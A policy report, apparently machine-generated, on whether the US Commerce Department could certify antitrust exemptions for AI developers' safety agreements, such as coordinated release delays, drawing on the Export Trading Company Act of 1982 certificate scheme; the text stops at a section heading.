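# The US Commerce Department and its AI center as certifier of antitrust exemptions for AI safety agreements

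## Why AI developers seek antitrust clearance and what a certifier does

US antitrust law forbids competing companies to agree not to compete, and good motives are a weak defense. This creates a legal risk for the companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several of them want to agree with their rivals to share what they learn about dangerous behavior, apply common safeguards, or hold back a model until someone has checked it. Any such deal between competing developers is a safety agreement, and one that has rivals postpone developing or releasing a model is a coordinated delay. A statute could address the legal risk by having a federal agency, the certifier, review each agreement and certify the ones that qualify for an antitrust exemption, which shields specified conduct from some or all antitrust liability.

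The Department of Commerce is an obvious candidate for certifier because it already does related work. Its trade arm, the International Trade Administration, helps American companies sell abroad, and Commerce certifies export agreements under the Export Trading Company Act of 1982 (the 1982 Act). Its agency for measurement and technical standards, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a unit that tests AI models, often before release, by voluntary arrangement with their developers. The government founded this unit as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in 2026. This report calls it "the AI center" under all three names. Commerce is also responsible for promoting American industry, including AI.

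### Agreements between rivals under the Sherman Act

The central text is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade a little, so courts do not apply the words literally. They judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means that once a plaintiff proves the agreement exists, the defendants' reasons for it do not matter. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes limits on output as a textbook case. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, the Supreme Court grouped them with price-fixing because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

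A promise of leniency from the federal government covers only part of what a company stands to lose under antitrust law. The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general can sue without waiting for either agency, and so can customers or competitors who say the agreement cost them money. Private plaintiffs who win collect treble damages, which are three times their proven loss. If a jury found that a coordinated delay had cost subscribers $100 million, the defendants would owe $300 million.

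Sharing test results carries little antitrust risk. If Anthropic tells OpenAI that a certain trick gets past its model's safeguards, both companies remain free to build, price and release what they like, and their customers lose nothing. A court would very probably apply the rule of reason and find little harm. The risk grows if the companies discuss prices, release dates or product plans, because rivals who know these things about each other can compete less hard without explicitly agreeing to. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated models that were already public in a 2025 joint exercise, and suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from testing unreleased ones.

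A coordinated delay is different. Suppose three developers agree to hold back any model that scores above a set mark on a test of cyber capability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The hold lasts 60 days, and the model has to pass a shared test before it goes on sale. Even if the developers are entirely sincere, their agreement is in form a promise among competitors to keep a product off the market, which lawyers call an output restraint. Buyers also lose access to a more capable model during the hold. Felstead cites figures from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, showing that the length of software task AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months, so 60 days is about half a doubling.

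Much depends on the design. Section 1 needs an agreement, and a developer that holds back its own model on its own judgment has agreed with nobody. Unfortunately a lone pause mostly just changes who is in front. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a collective scheme in which one developer's failed test pauses work on similar models at the other companies too, until the developers have met defined safety thresholds. Felstead ranks its variants by legal risk:

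- If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, there is little to worry about.
- If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failure still suppresses another's output.
- A formal pact among the developers runs the highest risk, because they commit themselves to curtail supply.

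Commitment, notice, verification and penalties for cheating keep developers to a delay, but a plaintiff can use those same terms to prove that the developers had an agreement.

The rule of reason also does not guarantee that a court will accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defense as an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might look more favorably on a monitored delay triggered by a failed test, because the risks from AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. That may be right, but a company's general counsel has to give advice now, and a wrong guess could lead to years of litigation.

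### What the fear has stopped

The most specific complaint comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It concerns distillation, the training of one model on a stronger model's outputs. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation has helped cut the lead to between four and six months. The evidence needed to detect distillation (suspicious accounts, network origins and prompt patterns) is spread across many companies. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Meserole as saying that the Forum's members "had to take a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and they had not discussed how to counter it at all.

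The same article gives an example closer to the 60-day agreement. A recent executive order asks developers to voluntarily let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release. Some companies might be willing to allow longer, but a company that did so alone would lose ground to its rivals, and arranging it with them would make it party to a coordinated delay. In-house lawyers do not find the law clear enough even to let a researcher who has discovered a flaw contact a counterpart at another company. Small startups may find the barrier higher because they have fewer lawyers.

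These claims all come from people with a stake in the answer. The Forum is the developers' own body, and the Just Security article was written by people working through the Law Reform Institute, which gave input on a bill to solve the problem. The article also concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may keep the companies apart, and nobody knows how much they would cooperate without the legal risk.

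Other lawyers reply that existing law already allows genuine safety work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing avenues leave developers more room than talk of a waiver suggests. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about the issue and published their answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most rejected a formal exemption. The most common view was that courts can handle the matter under the rule of reason, with some help from agency guidance or prompt replies to companies that ask about a particular plan. One contributor thought that a standard-setting organization could address the safety concerns under current law.

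The Chamber chose its experts, so they are not a representative sample of the profession, but their views do show that some people who are not hostile to the industry are also skeptical of an exemption. The reply is convincing for shared test results. It is weaker for the 60-day agreement because it assumes that a court would apply the rule of reason, which the companies' lawyers doubt.

### From guidance to exemption, 2024 to 2026

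In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaborations among competitors, with "safety zones" for joint work that was unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and did not replace them. They said the document relied on outdated policy and did not address technologies such as AI. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, dissented.

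In 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. In *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked for a safe harbor covering AI safety and security work. It endorsed a proposal to exclude "naked" agreements on price or output, meaning those that serve no legitimate joint purpose. The dispute over the 60-day agreement is whether it is naked in this sense, so a safe harbor with that exclusion might leave the legality of a coordinated delay largely unsettled.

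In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He asked Washington for a narrow antitrust exemption so that competitors could hold safety talks, which governments would need to permit but not join, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, voiced support almost immediately. Altman soon added that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, then disclosed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

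On 18 September four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products in breach of section 1. They seek treble damages and an injunction. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). These events only partly support either side's account. Fear of antitrust law did not prevent weeks of joint work among three of the largest developers, but the lawsuit that the lawyers had feared was filed within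 about a week of the essay.

Officials were unenthusiastic about an exemption. Ferguson, speaking personally on 15 September, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports his reasoning that regulation raises barriers to newcomers and an exemption would then spare the incumbents from competing with each other. This is broadly consistent with his 2024 dissent, since guidance explains what the law allows, while an exemption changes it. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging". Law360 describes the request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations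 in Amodei's essay. That difference may explain some of the disagreement.

Congress has been less uniformly hostile. Earlier in 2026, senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Outside government, Karpf (2026) raises a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepting that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but asking why the industry should police itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic, which wants everyone to slow down, is currently winning.

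### Kinds of clearance

A company can seek several kinds of legal assurance before it acts. They differ in who decides, when the decision is made, and whom the company is protected against.

| Form | What the companies do | What they get | Who can still sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Describe a plan to the Justice Department and wait for a reply | A statement of whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan | Private parties and states; the department too, if it changes its mind |
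| Notification | Report a joint research venture to the Justice Department and the FTC | Damages limited to the actual loss, for ventures that qualify | The same parties as before, for smaller sums |
| Self-executing exemption | Act first, and show later that the conduct fits the statute | Immunity for whatever does fit | Anyone who argues that it does not fit |
| Certification | Apply to an agency and wait for its decision | Protection for named companies and specified conduct | Depends on the statute; at the least, parties who say that the companies went beyond the certified terms |

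The Chamber's experts prefer the business review letter. It requires no new law and would make the companies write down their plan. However, it often takes months and doesn't protect them from a suit like *Buist*. The FTC's advisory opinions have similar limits.

Notification comes from the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees qualifying joint ventures review under the rule of reason and shields those that notify the government from treble damages. The Act would be promising for joint safety research if it did not expressly exclude agreements that restrict output. It would not protect the 60-day agreement unless Congress amended it, as Felstead proposes, to cover restrictions with a demonstrable link to reducing risk. Fast-moving safety work also often has no formal contract to file.

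The model for a self-executing exemption, which applies without an agency's advance approval, is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law did not prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Companies remained nervous because the announcement did not bind private plaintiffs or states, and 20 months later the Act declared that such sharing does not violate the antitrust laws. A bill of July 2026 would extend this approach to AI security risks, with prior notice to the Justice Department for coordinated delays. The drawback is that a company learns for certain whether it was covered only when somebody sues, and under the bill it would have to prove its own good faith.

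Certification moves the decision to the start. An official reads the actual agreement, can demand changes, and names the companies and the conduct that the certificate protects. That costs time, which matters if the danger is a model due out next week. It also puts the burden of a mistake in a new place. If the certifier approves a cartel that has dressed itself up as a safety program, the cartel's customers lose some or all of their right to damages. (Congress could avoid the whole problem by ordering developers to stop at a given capability threshold, since obeying a law is no conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely soon.)

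### Three abilities

To do its job well, a certifier must be able to judge both the safety claim and the harm to competition, and treat the applicants, their rivals and the public impartially.

Judging the safety claim is technical work. For the 60-day agreement, the certifier would have to know whether the cyber score tracks real danger, whether the shared test measures anything useful, and whether 60 days is long enough for defenders to make use of. It would also want to know what happens to a model that still fails on day 60. It would probably need to examine unreleased models itself or take the applicants' word. The antitrust agencies were not set up to do this work. One of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection objected that weighing lost competition against benefits of another kind is beyond the agencies' remit and expertise. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants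 them to align any safe harbor with technical benchmarks from bodies such as NIST, which would make NIST a source of expertise and leave the decision with the antitrust agencies.

Assessing the harm to competition calls for economists and antitrust lawyers. They would need to determine which of the three developers was about to release a model, how much business it would have taken from the other two, whether a shorter hold would be enough, and whether the staff who compare scores could learn each other's release plans. Another of the Chamber's experts recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. This can happen even when the safety case is sound, because a delay can reduce a real danger and still run longer than necessary because it is profitable. The hold also affects competition with developers outside the agreement. If foreign developers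 trail by four to six months, as Meserole testified, a 60-day hold could give up between a third and a half of that lead, unless it also deprives them of a model to distill.

Impartiality is harder to secure through hiring. The applicants will be large companies with good lawyers and constant contact with the agency. A fourth developer, which had no part in choosing the score or the test, may find that customers and regulators now expect it to meet both, and the subscribers who wait 60 days for a better model will probably have no part in the process. Ferguson's suspicion is fundamentally about this kind of capture. An agency can also be biased against the applicants. If its political leaders want American AI to move as fast as possible, it might refuse a delay that deserved approval, and the people exposed to the dangerous model could not file an application themselves.

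## How Commerce certifies export agreements under the 1982 Act

Commerce already certifies agreements between competitors for antitrust protection, but only if the agreements concern exports. Title III of the 1982 Act created the scheme, and the department added the details by regulation. Anyone who wants Commerce to certify AI safety agreements can cite the scheme as a precedent, so it matters what Congress told the department to decide and how much protection a certificate gives.

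### An exemption that exporters did not trust

An earlier, simpler law, the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918, exempted export associations from the Sherman Act as long as they did not restrain trade inside the United States or the exports of a domestic competitor. An association had to file papers with the FTC but did not need advance approval of its plans, so the Act worked much like a self-executing exemption.

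In 1949 a federal court denied the Webb-Pomerene antitrust exemption to alkali producers who had divided world markets with foreign companies. A year later another court allowed manufacturers with four-fifths of American coated abrasive exports to sell abroad through a single body that fixed prices and quotas. Golden and Kolb (1983), in *Export Trading Company Act of 1982*, found the rulings hard to reconcile and thought the uncertainty discouraged exporters. Webb-Pomerene associations handled about 19 percent of American exports in the early 1930s and as little as 1.5 percent in 1976. Legal doubt was probably only part of the reason for the decline, because the exemption didn't cover services, which were a growing share of the economy.

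Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced a replacement in 1978. The Senate voted 77 to 0 in 1980, and 93 to 0 in 1981, to pass a version with advance certification. The House was more doubtful. Garvey (1983), who had been counsel to the House subcommittee on monopolies, explains in *Exports, Banking and Antitrust* that its members saw serious antitrust problems and too little time to consider them. Peter Rodino, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, wanted no new exemption and no new regulatory machinery. He proposed clarifying that the Sherman Act does not reach conduct whose effects fall abroad.

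Rodino's idea became Title IV of the same law. The Sherman Act now applies to export conduct only if that conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on American domestic or import trade, or on the exports of someone doing business in the United States. The House committee behind Title IV expected the test to give businesses, lawyers and judges a clear benchmark, according to its report, *H.R. Rep. 97-686* (1982). Exporters could therefore apply the Title IV test themselves or ask for a certificate under Title III.

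### Why Commerce got the job

Ryan (1983) describes in *The Export Trading Company Act of 1982* how the two chambers disagreed about who should issue the certificates and on what terms. The Senate chose Commerce, limited certificates to export trading companies and associations, and wrote special standards loosely based on Webb-Pomerene. The House chose the Justice Department, opened the process to any person, used the ordinary antitrust laws as the standard, and let injured parties sue for single damages.

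The final law is a compromise. Commerce issues the certificate of review, but only if the Attorney General concurs. Any American person or company can apply, and injured parties can sue for single damages, as the House wanted. The standards are the Senate's, although the members who negotiated the final text said they meant these standards to "encompass the full range of the antitrust laws".

The main argument for choosing Commerce was that it already promoted exports. U.S. Congress' *Export Trading Company Act of 1982* (1982) states in its opening findings that the department "is responsible for the development and promotion of United States exports". The section that creates the certifying power is headed "Export trade promotion duties of Secretary of Commerce", and it allows the Secretary to issue certificates "to promote and encourage export trade". Distrust of the antitrust agencies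 may also have helped. Golden and Kolb mention commentators who saw outright hostility to the older Webb-Pomerene exemption at both the Justice Department and the FTC, and the Justice Department had concluded in 1977 that the exemption was unnecessary.

Commerce was not chosen for its antitrust expertise. Golden and Kolb noted that Commerce lacked the Justice Department's experience and predicted that Justice would exercise "a de facto veto power". They suggested that Commerce run the procedure and leave the antitrust questions to Justice. Senator John Heinz had discussed this division of labor at a hearing in 1981.

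Besides having Commerce certify export agreements, the 1982 Act ordered it to set up an office to promote export associations and trading companies "to the greatest extent feasible". The government sponsored conferences in 27 cities to explain how to form them. In 1988 Congress also gave the office the job of helping other export intermediaries, according to the note to the U.S. Code's *Export trade promotion duties of Secretary of Commerce*. Applicants pay no fee, and according to the International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company Act FAQ*, Commerce specialists will counsel them for free and help them prepare the application. The applicants then send it to the same team.

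This arrangement made sense for exports because Congress wanted more joint exporting, and a helpful office could steer small companies toward legal plans. But it means the Attorney General has to provide much of the skepticism. The office's promotional duty could also make it reluctant to certify a coordinated delay, because the certificate would help keep an American product off the market for a while.

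### From application to certificate

An applicant must describe conduct "limited to export trade". Foreign companies cannot apply, but an American applicant can bring them under the certificate by naming them as members. The International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company Act* regulations require the applicant to list everyone seeking protection and supply two years of domestic and export sales figures for each. The applicant must also estimate total American sales by all companies, describe each activity it wants covered, and identify the antitrust concern each activity raises. If competitors will exchange information about their domestic prices, production or sales, the applicant must disclose this even if it seeks no protection for the exchange.

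Commerce has five working days to check that the application is complete. Then a 90-day clock starts.

| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 | Commerce sends the application, with any other relevant information it has, to the Attorney General |
| 10 | Commerce sends a public notice to the Federal Register, the government's official journal; anyone interested has 20 days from publication to comment |
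| 60 | Commerce sends the Attorney General a proposed certificate |
| 80 | The Attorney General objects, with reasons, or counts as having agreed |
| 90 | Commerce issues the certificate or refuses it |

The decision can take longer than 90 days. The 90-day period stops running when either department asks the applicant for more information, and Commerce can take another 30 days if the applicant agrees. Applicants with a special need for speed, such as a bidding deadline, can request a decision within 45 days, but the Attorney General has to agree to the faster schedule. In every case, Commerce must wait at least 30 days after the public notice before issuing a certificate.

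The statute bars Commerce from issuing a certificate unless the Attorney General agrees that the application meets the standards, but the regulations treat silence as agreement. The Attorney General normally has 20 days to respond to the proposed certificate, and may have only five working days on the faster schedule. Justice Department lawyers will already have had the application for weeks by then, but a certificate could still take effect because the department missed the deadline.

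Either department can insist on conditions. A typical condition forbids members from intentionally exchanging competitively sensitive information except where the certificate explicitly allows it. Commerce must consult the applicant before changing the applicant's draft of the certificate.

If Commerce refuses an application, it must give reasons. The applicant has 30 days to ask for reconsideration, and Commerce can reverse itself only with the Attorney General's agreement. Nobody can use the refusal or the reasons as evidence to support an antitrust claim, and the applicant can get its documents back. Without these protections, a cautious lawyer might advise a client never to apply, because a refusal would be so useful to a plaintiff.

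### Changes, revocation and review

A certificate has no fixed expiry date. The holder must promptly report any relevant change and file an annual report, which Commerce passes to the Attorney General. A holder that wants to do something new must apply for an amendment through the same procedure. If Commerce grants the amendment, it takes effect from the day the application was complete, so the protection also covers the months of review.

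The Attorney General has more power over revocation than over issuance. If either the Secretary of Commerce or the Attorney General has reason to believe that the holder's conduct no longer meets the standards, Commerce must ask the holder for information. If either then concludes that it does not, Commerce must revoke the certificate or narrow it, so Commerce cannot keep a certificate in force over the Attorney General's objection. Revocation is fairly slow, because the holder gets 30 days to answer the first notice and the revocation takes effect between 30 and 90 days after the final decision. The Justice Department also cannot serve a civil investigative demand, its usual tool for compelling documents before a lawsuit, on a certificate holder that is the target of the investigation.

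Companies that apply have to reveal a good deal about their business. Congress exempted everything they submit from the Freedom of Information Act and forbade officials to disclose confidential commercial or financial information if that would harm the company. The ban has exceptions for Congress, court proceedings, and disclosures that Commerce considers necessary to decide the application. The certificate itself is public. Garvey thought that disclosure and continuing oversight would most burden small and medium-sized exporters, the companies Congress most wanted to help.

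Anyone "aggrieved" by a decision to grant, refuse, modify or revoke a certificate has 30 days to ask a federal district court to set it aside as erroneous. A rival can therefore challenge a certificate without waiting for the conduct to cause damage. The court's record includes the Attorney General's response to Commerce. Courts cannot review anything else that the Commerce Secretary or the Attorney General does under Title III, such as a decision not to open revocation proceedings.

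### The four standards

U.S. Congress' *Act of October 8, 1982* (1982) requires Commerce to issue a certificate if the applicant shows that its conduct meets four standards and the Attorney General concurs. The International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company Act* guidelines explain how the Commerce and Justice Departments apply these requirements.

- **Competition.** The conduct must not substantially lessen competition or restrain trade within the United States, or substantially restrain a competitor's exports. When competitors apply together, the departments first consider whether the joint work could affect an American market at all. If it could, they look at the market as though the participants had merged. Four companies with a combined 20 percent of a market of 20 equal firms would cause no concern. In a more concentrated market, the departments would also look at things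 like how easily new companies can enter and whether the participants have coordinated prices or output before. Winning export business from a rival through hard competition is allowed.
- **Prices.** The conduct must not "unreasonably enhance, stabilize, or depress" American prices for the same class of goods or services. If foreign demand draws goods abroad and makes them dearer at home, that alone is not unreasonable. The departments will refuse a certificate if the purpose is to manipulate domestic prices, including by manipulating domestic supply.
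- **Unfair methods.** The conduct must not involve unfair methods of competition against other exporters of the same class of goods or services. This overlaps heavily with the protection of competitors' exports. Garvey worried about it because the phrase comes from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which is vague and which private parties cannot enforce. Under Title III they can sue over it.
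- **Resale.** The conduct must not include anything that could reasonably be expected to lead to the sale of the exported goods or services in the United States. This is meant to stop the effects of an export cartel from coming home. The guidelines are gentler than the statute, since they add the question of whether the domestic sales might have a substantial impact. Exported parts that return inside a finished foreign product do not count against the applicant.

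It is unclear whether these standards are looser than ordinary antitrust law. Golden and Kolb thought the price standard was a significant departure from ordinary law, because courts normally condemn price-fixing without asking whether its effects are reasonable. Garvey read the standards more strictly, arguing that if they cover the full range of the antitrust laws, Commerce may not authorize anyone to violate those laws. The negotiators' statement supports Garvey, as do the guidelines, which describe Title III as creating a certification process "without amending the antitrust laws".

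On Garvey's reading, a certificate mostly gives an exporter official confirmation that its plan was already legal. That is valuable to a nervous company, but developers coordinating a delay would need much more. Their certifier would need the authority to permit conduct that a court might otherwise condemn.

The four standards also cover only harms that the applicant must avoid, not whether the agreement does any good. Congress had already decided that exports were good for the country, so Commerce does not have to determine whether a particular joint sales office will increase them. A certifier of safety agreements would have to determine whether each agreement is beneficial, because if the shared test in the 60-day agreement is useless, the public loses competition and gets nothing in return.

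### What the holder gets

As long as the companies named in a certificate stay within its terms, it protects them from nearly all criminal and civil antitrust cases that federal or state authorities could bring over the conduct it describes. This protection is far stronger than what a business review letter offers.

Private parties can still sue, but on worse terms. They have to show that the conduct injured them and that it fails one of the four standards. The law changes the usual position in four ways:

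- A successful plaintiff recovers actual damages, with interest and legal costs, instead of treble damages. It can also get an injunction.
- The plaintiff must sue within two years of learning that the conduct fails the standards, and no later than four years after the claim arises.
- The court presumes that conduct within the certificate meets the standards, and the plaintiff has to prove otherwise.
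- If the court finds that the conduct does meet them, it must award the defendant its legal costs, including reasonable attorney's fees.

If a new AI law copied these terms, the developers in the earlier example of a delay that cost subscribers $100 million would owe that sum plus interest and costs, rather than three times as much. The fee rule might matter even more, because the four consumers who brought *Buist v. Anthropic* would have risked paying the lawyers of four very large companies. That risk would discourage weak cases, as Congress intended, but probably some good ones too.

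The protection from government suits has one exception. The Attorney General can seek an injunction against conduct "threatening clear and irreparable harm to the national interest". Neither Commerce nor a state can invoke this exception, and Title III does not define the national interest. If an AI law copied the phrase, an Attorney General might use it against a safety agreement that was hiding a real danger, or against a delay that the administration thought would help China.

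The protection also covers only the companies named in the certificate and only conduct within its terms. Companies that go beyond those terms face the usual treble damages and possible prosecution. A certificate obtained by fraud is void from the beginning. Certificates also don't bind foreign authorities. American developers sell their models around the world, so a certified worldwide delay could still lead to a competition case in Europe.

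### The 60-day agreement as an application

If the three developers applied to Commerce for a certificate covering their 60-day agreement, the departments would probably reject the application before reaching the four standards, because they first check whether the conduct is export trade. Selling foreign customers access to a model plausibly qualifies, since Congress included "data-based services" in the definition of services. But the developers would also be withholding the model from Americans, so their conduct would not be limited to export trade.

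The agreement would also do badly on the standards, and would almost certainly fail the one on competition. The three developers compete for the same American customers, and each would promise not to sell those customers its best model for two months. If the departments treated the three as one merged company, that company would have a large share of a concentrated market that few newcomers can afford to enter. The developers could reply that the delay prevents cyberattacks, but the standard does not count that benefit.

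It is harder to predict whether the delay would meet the price standard. With no better model on sale, the developers would be under less pressure to cut the price of existing subscriptions, so the delay might stabilize prices. The developers would argue that they did not intend to affect prices and that any effect was reasonable. They might be right, but they would have the burden of showing it.

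The unfair-methods standard looks easier to meet. A fourth developer could still sell abroad during a 60-day hold, and might even gain customers. But the agreement could fail that standard if the three developers used their shared test to persuade foreign buyers that an untested rival was unsafe.

The resale standard fits AI models awkwardly because Congress was thinking of goods that leave the country and come back, whereas a new model usually goes on sale at home and abroad at the same time. On day 60 the developers would start selling Americans the same service they export. The standard's wording seems to rule this out, although the agreement's main problem is that it prevents domestic sales.

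The developers could fix the eligibility problem by delaying only foreign sales. This would do little for safety, since anyone in the United States could still use the model for an attack, and foreign users would try to get access through American accounts. The delay might have some value against distillation. The guidelines list customers' identities in export markets as an example of information that competing American sellers could share under a certificate. Developers could argue that this covers a shared list of foreign accounts suspected of distillation. They would have to keep domestic customers out of the exchange, which may be difficult when they are still trying to find out where an account is really located. For purely foreign conduct, Title IV may already give them enough protection.

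Commerce could not extend the Act to a domestic delay by changing its regulations. It would need a new law, because Congress limited the Act to export trade in the statute itself, and three of the four standards also protect American markets.

### What a new law could copy

Much of the procedure would transfer easily to AI safety agreements. Developers could apply in advance, naming the members and describing the conduct, and the public could comment on a summary. The certifier could attach conditions, such as a ban on sharing release dates. Little change would be needed to the rules on annual reports, fraud and challenges by rivals, or to the rule that a refusal to certify cannot be used as evidence. Congress could also keep the concurrence rule, with one agency judging safety and another judging competition, as some current proposals do.

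The timetable is a bigger problem. It makes little sense to wait 90 days, or even 45, for permission to hold a model back for 60. One solution is to certify the rule instead of each delay. The three developers would apply once, for an agreement covering any future model that scores above the mark. The 1982 Act offers some support for this. Golden and Kolb doubted that Congress had wanted exporters to seek approval case by case, because that would take too long and deter them. But a standing certificate gives the certifier less control, because it would be approving delays of models that do not exist yet, based on a test that may go out of date.

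Revocation would also have to be faster. If the Attorney General discovered on the first day of a 60-day hold that the developers were using it to protect their profits, the existing procedure could easily outlast the hold. A new law could let the certifier suspend protection immediately, before the hearing. It could also drop the rule that silence counts as concurrence, at least for coordinated delays, where a missed deadline would harm consumers more than it does in most export cases.

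The confidentiality rules bar officials from disclosing commercial and financial information whose release would harm the company that submitted it. They don't cover information whose release would harm other people, a gap that exporters had no reason to notice. An application for a safety agreement might include such information, for example a method for getting a model to attack a power grid. The certifier would need authority to keep these details secret while still telling a fourth developer enough about the test to object to it.

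The standards would need the most rewriting. Congress would have to require evidence of a real danger, a link between that danger and the restriction, and a reason why a shorter or looser agreement would not be enough. It would also have to decide how much harm to competition a given reduction in risk can justify. Title III contains no standard for this trade-off, and Commerce has never had to make it under that title.

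## What four decades of export certificates and lawsuits show

In *Testimony of John J. Sullivan* (2005), the Commerce Department's general counsel told the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress had set up to review the antitrust laws, that in 23 years no certificate of review had approved conduct that a court later found illegal. Supporters of Commerce as a certifier can cite this record, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the program is small and most of the agreements it covers could hardly have hurt anyone in the United States.

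### The size of the program

When President Reagan signed the 1982 Act, Commerce predicted more than $11 billion in extra sales and 350,000 new jobs within five years. Golden and Kolb rightly thought this might be too optimistic. According to GAO's *Export Promotion* (1986), an audit for Congress, Commerce had issued only 57 certificates by October 1985. Mendelowitz's *Implementation of the Export Trading Company Act of 1982* (1986) put the total at 62 in June 1986.

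Twenty years later the program had grown a little. At the Antitrust Modernization Commission's *Public Hearing* (2005), Sullivan and a colleague said that about 80 certificates were in force and that Commerce issued six or seven new ones and nearly 20 amendments a year. The program has since shrunk. Commerce counted 69 certificate holders and expected about nine applications a year in its *Supporting Statement*, a 2024 paperwork filing.

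| Date | Certificates | Companies covered | Staff or cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1986 | 62 issued so far | About 263 | 17 staff, who also did promotion | Mendelowitz |
| December 2005 | About 80 in force | About 3,000 | Three part-time professionals and a full-time administrator | Antitrust Modernization Commission |
| 2024 | 69 in force | Not stated | About $100,000 a year | U.S. Department of Commerce |

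The company counts are unreliable. Sullivan told the hearing there were 3,000 companies but put the number at 5,000 in his written testimony the same day. Nobody appears to have published a running total of certificates issued, refused, withdrawn or revoked since 1982. If Commerce issued six or seven certificates a year from mid-1986 to the end of 2005, it had issued roughly 190 by then, and more than half were no longer in force.

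Sullivan conceded that the program had created fewer jobs than expected, even within the Commerce Department. The $100,000 does not cover Commerce's lawyers or the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which also review applications. Even so, such a small sum suggests that the office mostly reads what applicants send it. An AI certifier that tested models would need far more money.

### What the certificates allow

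Northwest Fruit Exporters, a trade association, has held its certificate since 1984 and applied to amend it in July 2025. PolicyRisk's *Fruit Exporters Seek Updated Legal Shield for Overseas Sales* counts 71 members named in the application. One proposed change would add sweet cherries to Pine Canyon Growers' existing coverage for apples. The file number suggests that this would be the 36th amendment. According to Sullivan, the association also uses its certificate when members plan a joint response to foreign governments' trade cases.

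Other recent notices are similar. Commerce issued an amended certificate to the Alaska Longline Cod Commission in December 2024, according to its Federal Register notice. A group of California almond exporters asked to add a member in 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *California Almond Group Updates Export Trade Certificate for Smoother Overseas Deals*. Since every added member needs an amendment, much of the program's work is probably processing amendments like these.

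At the other extreme, the International Trade Administration lists a certificate that covers one man, John L. Koenig, and any employee acting on his behalf. Its terms distinguish suppliers, who make or sell a product, from intermediaries, who help sell it abroad.

Koenig's certificate appears to be vertical, meaning it covers deals between an exporter and its suppliers or foreign distributors, such as a promise to deal only with each other. Mendelowitz put 32 of the first 62 certificates in this group. Another 28 were mainly horizontal, meaning American competitors joined to fix prices abroad or divide up foreign markets, customers or quotas. So nearly half of the early certificates covered conduct that would plainly be a cartel if the same companies did it in the United States.

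The horizontal certificates closest to a safety agreement are those for tariff quotas. The European Union admits a fixed quantity of American rice at little or no duty, and an industry association, acting under a certificate, runs a bidding process to decide which exporters can use the quota. According to *Data on Total U.S. Exports and U.S. Exports Directly Attributable to Certificates*, which Commerce sent to the commission after the hearing, the quota covered more than 38,500 metric tons of milled and semi-milled rice. Similar certificates covered corn syrup for Mexico and chicken leg quarters for Central America.

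These exporters are competitors administering a shared limit, as the developers in the 60-day agreement would be. But governments negotiated the exporters' limit, and the exporters only divide it up. Developers who wanted to rely on this precedent would do better if the government set the length and trigger of their hold.

### Horizons v. Baldrige

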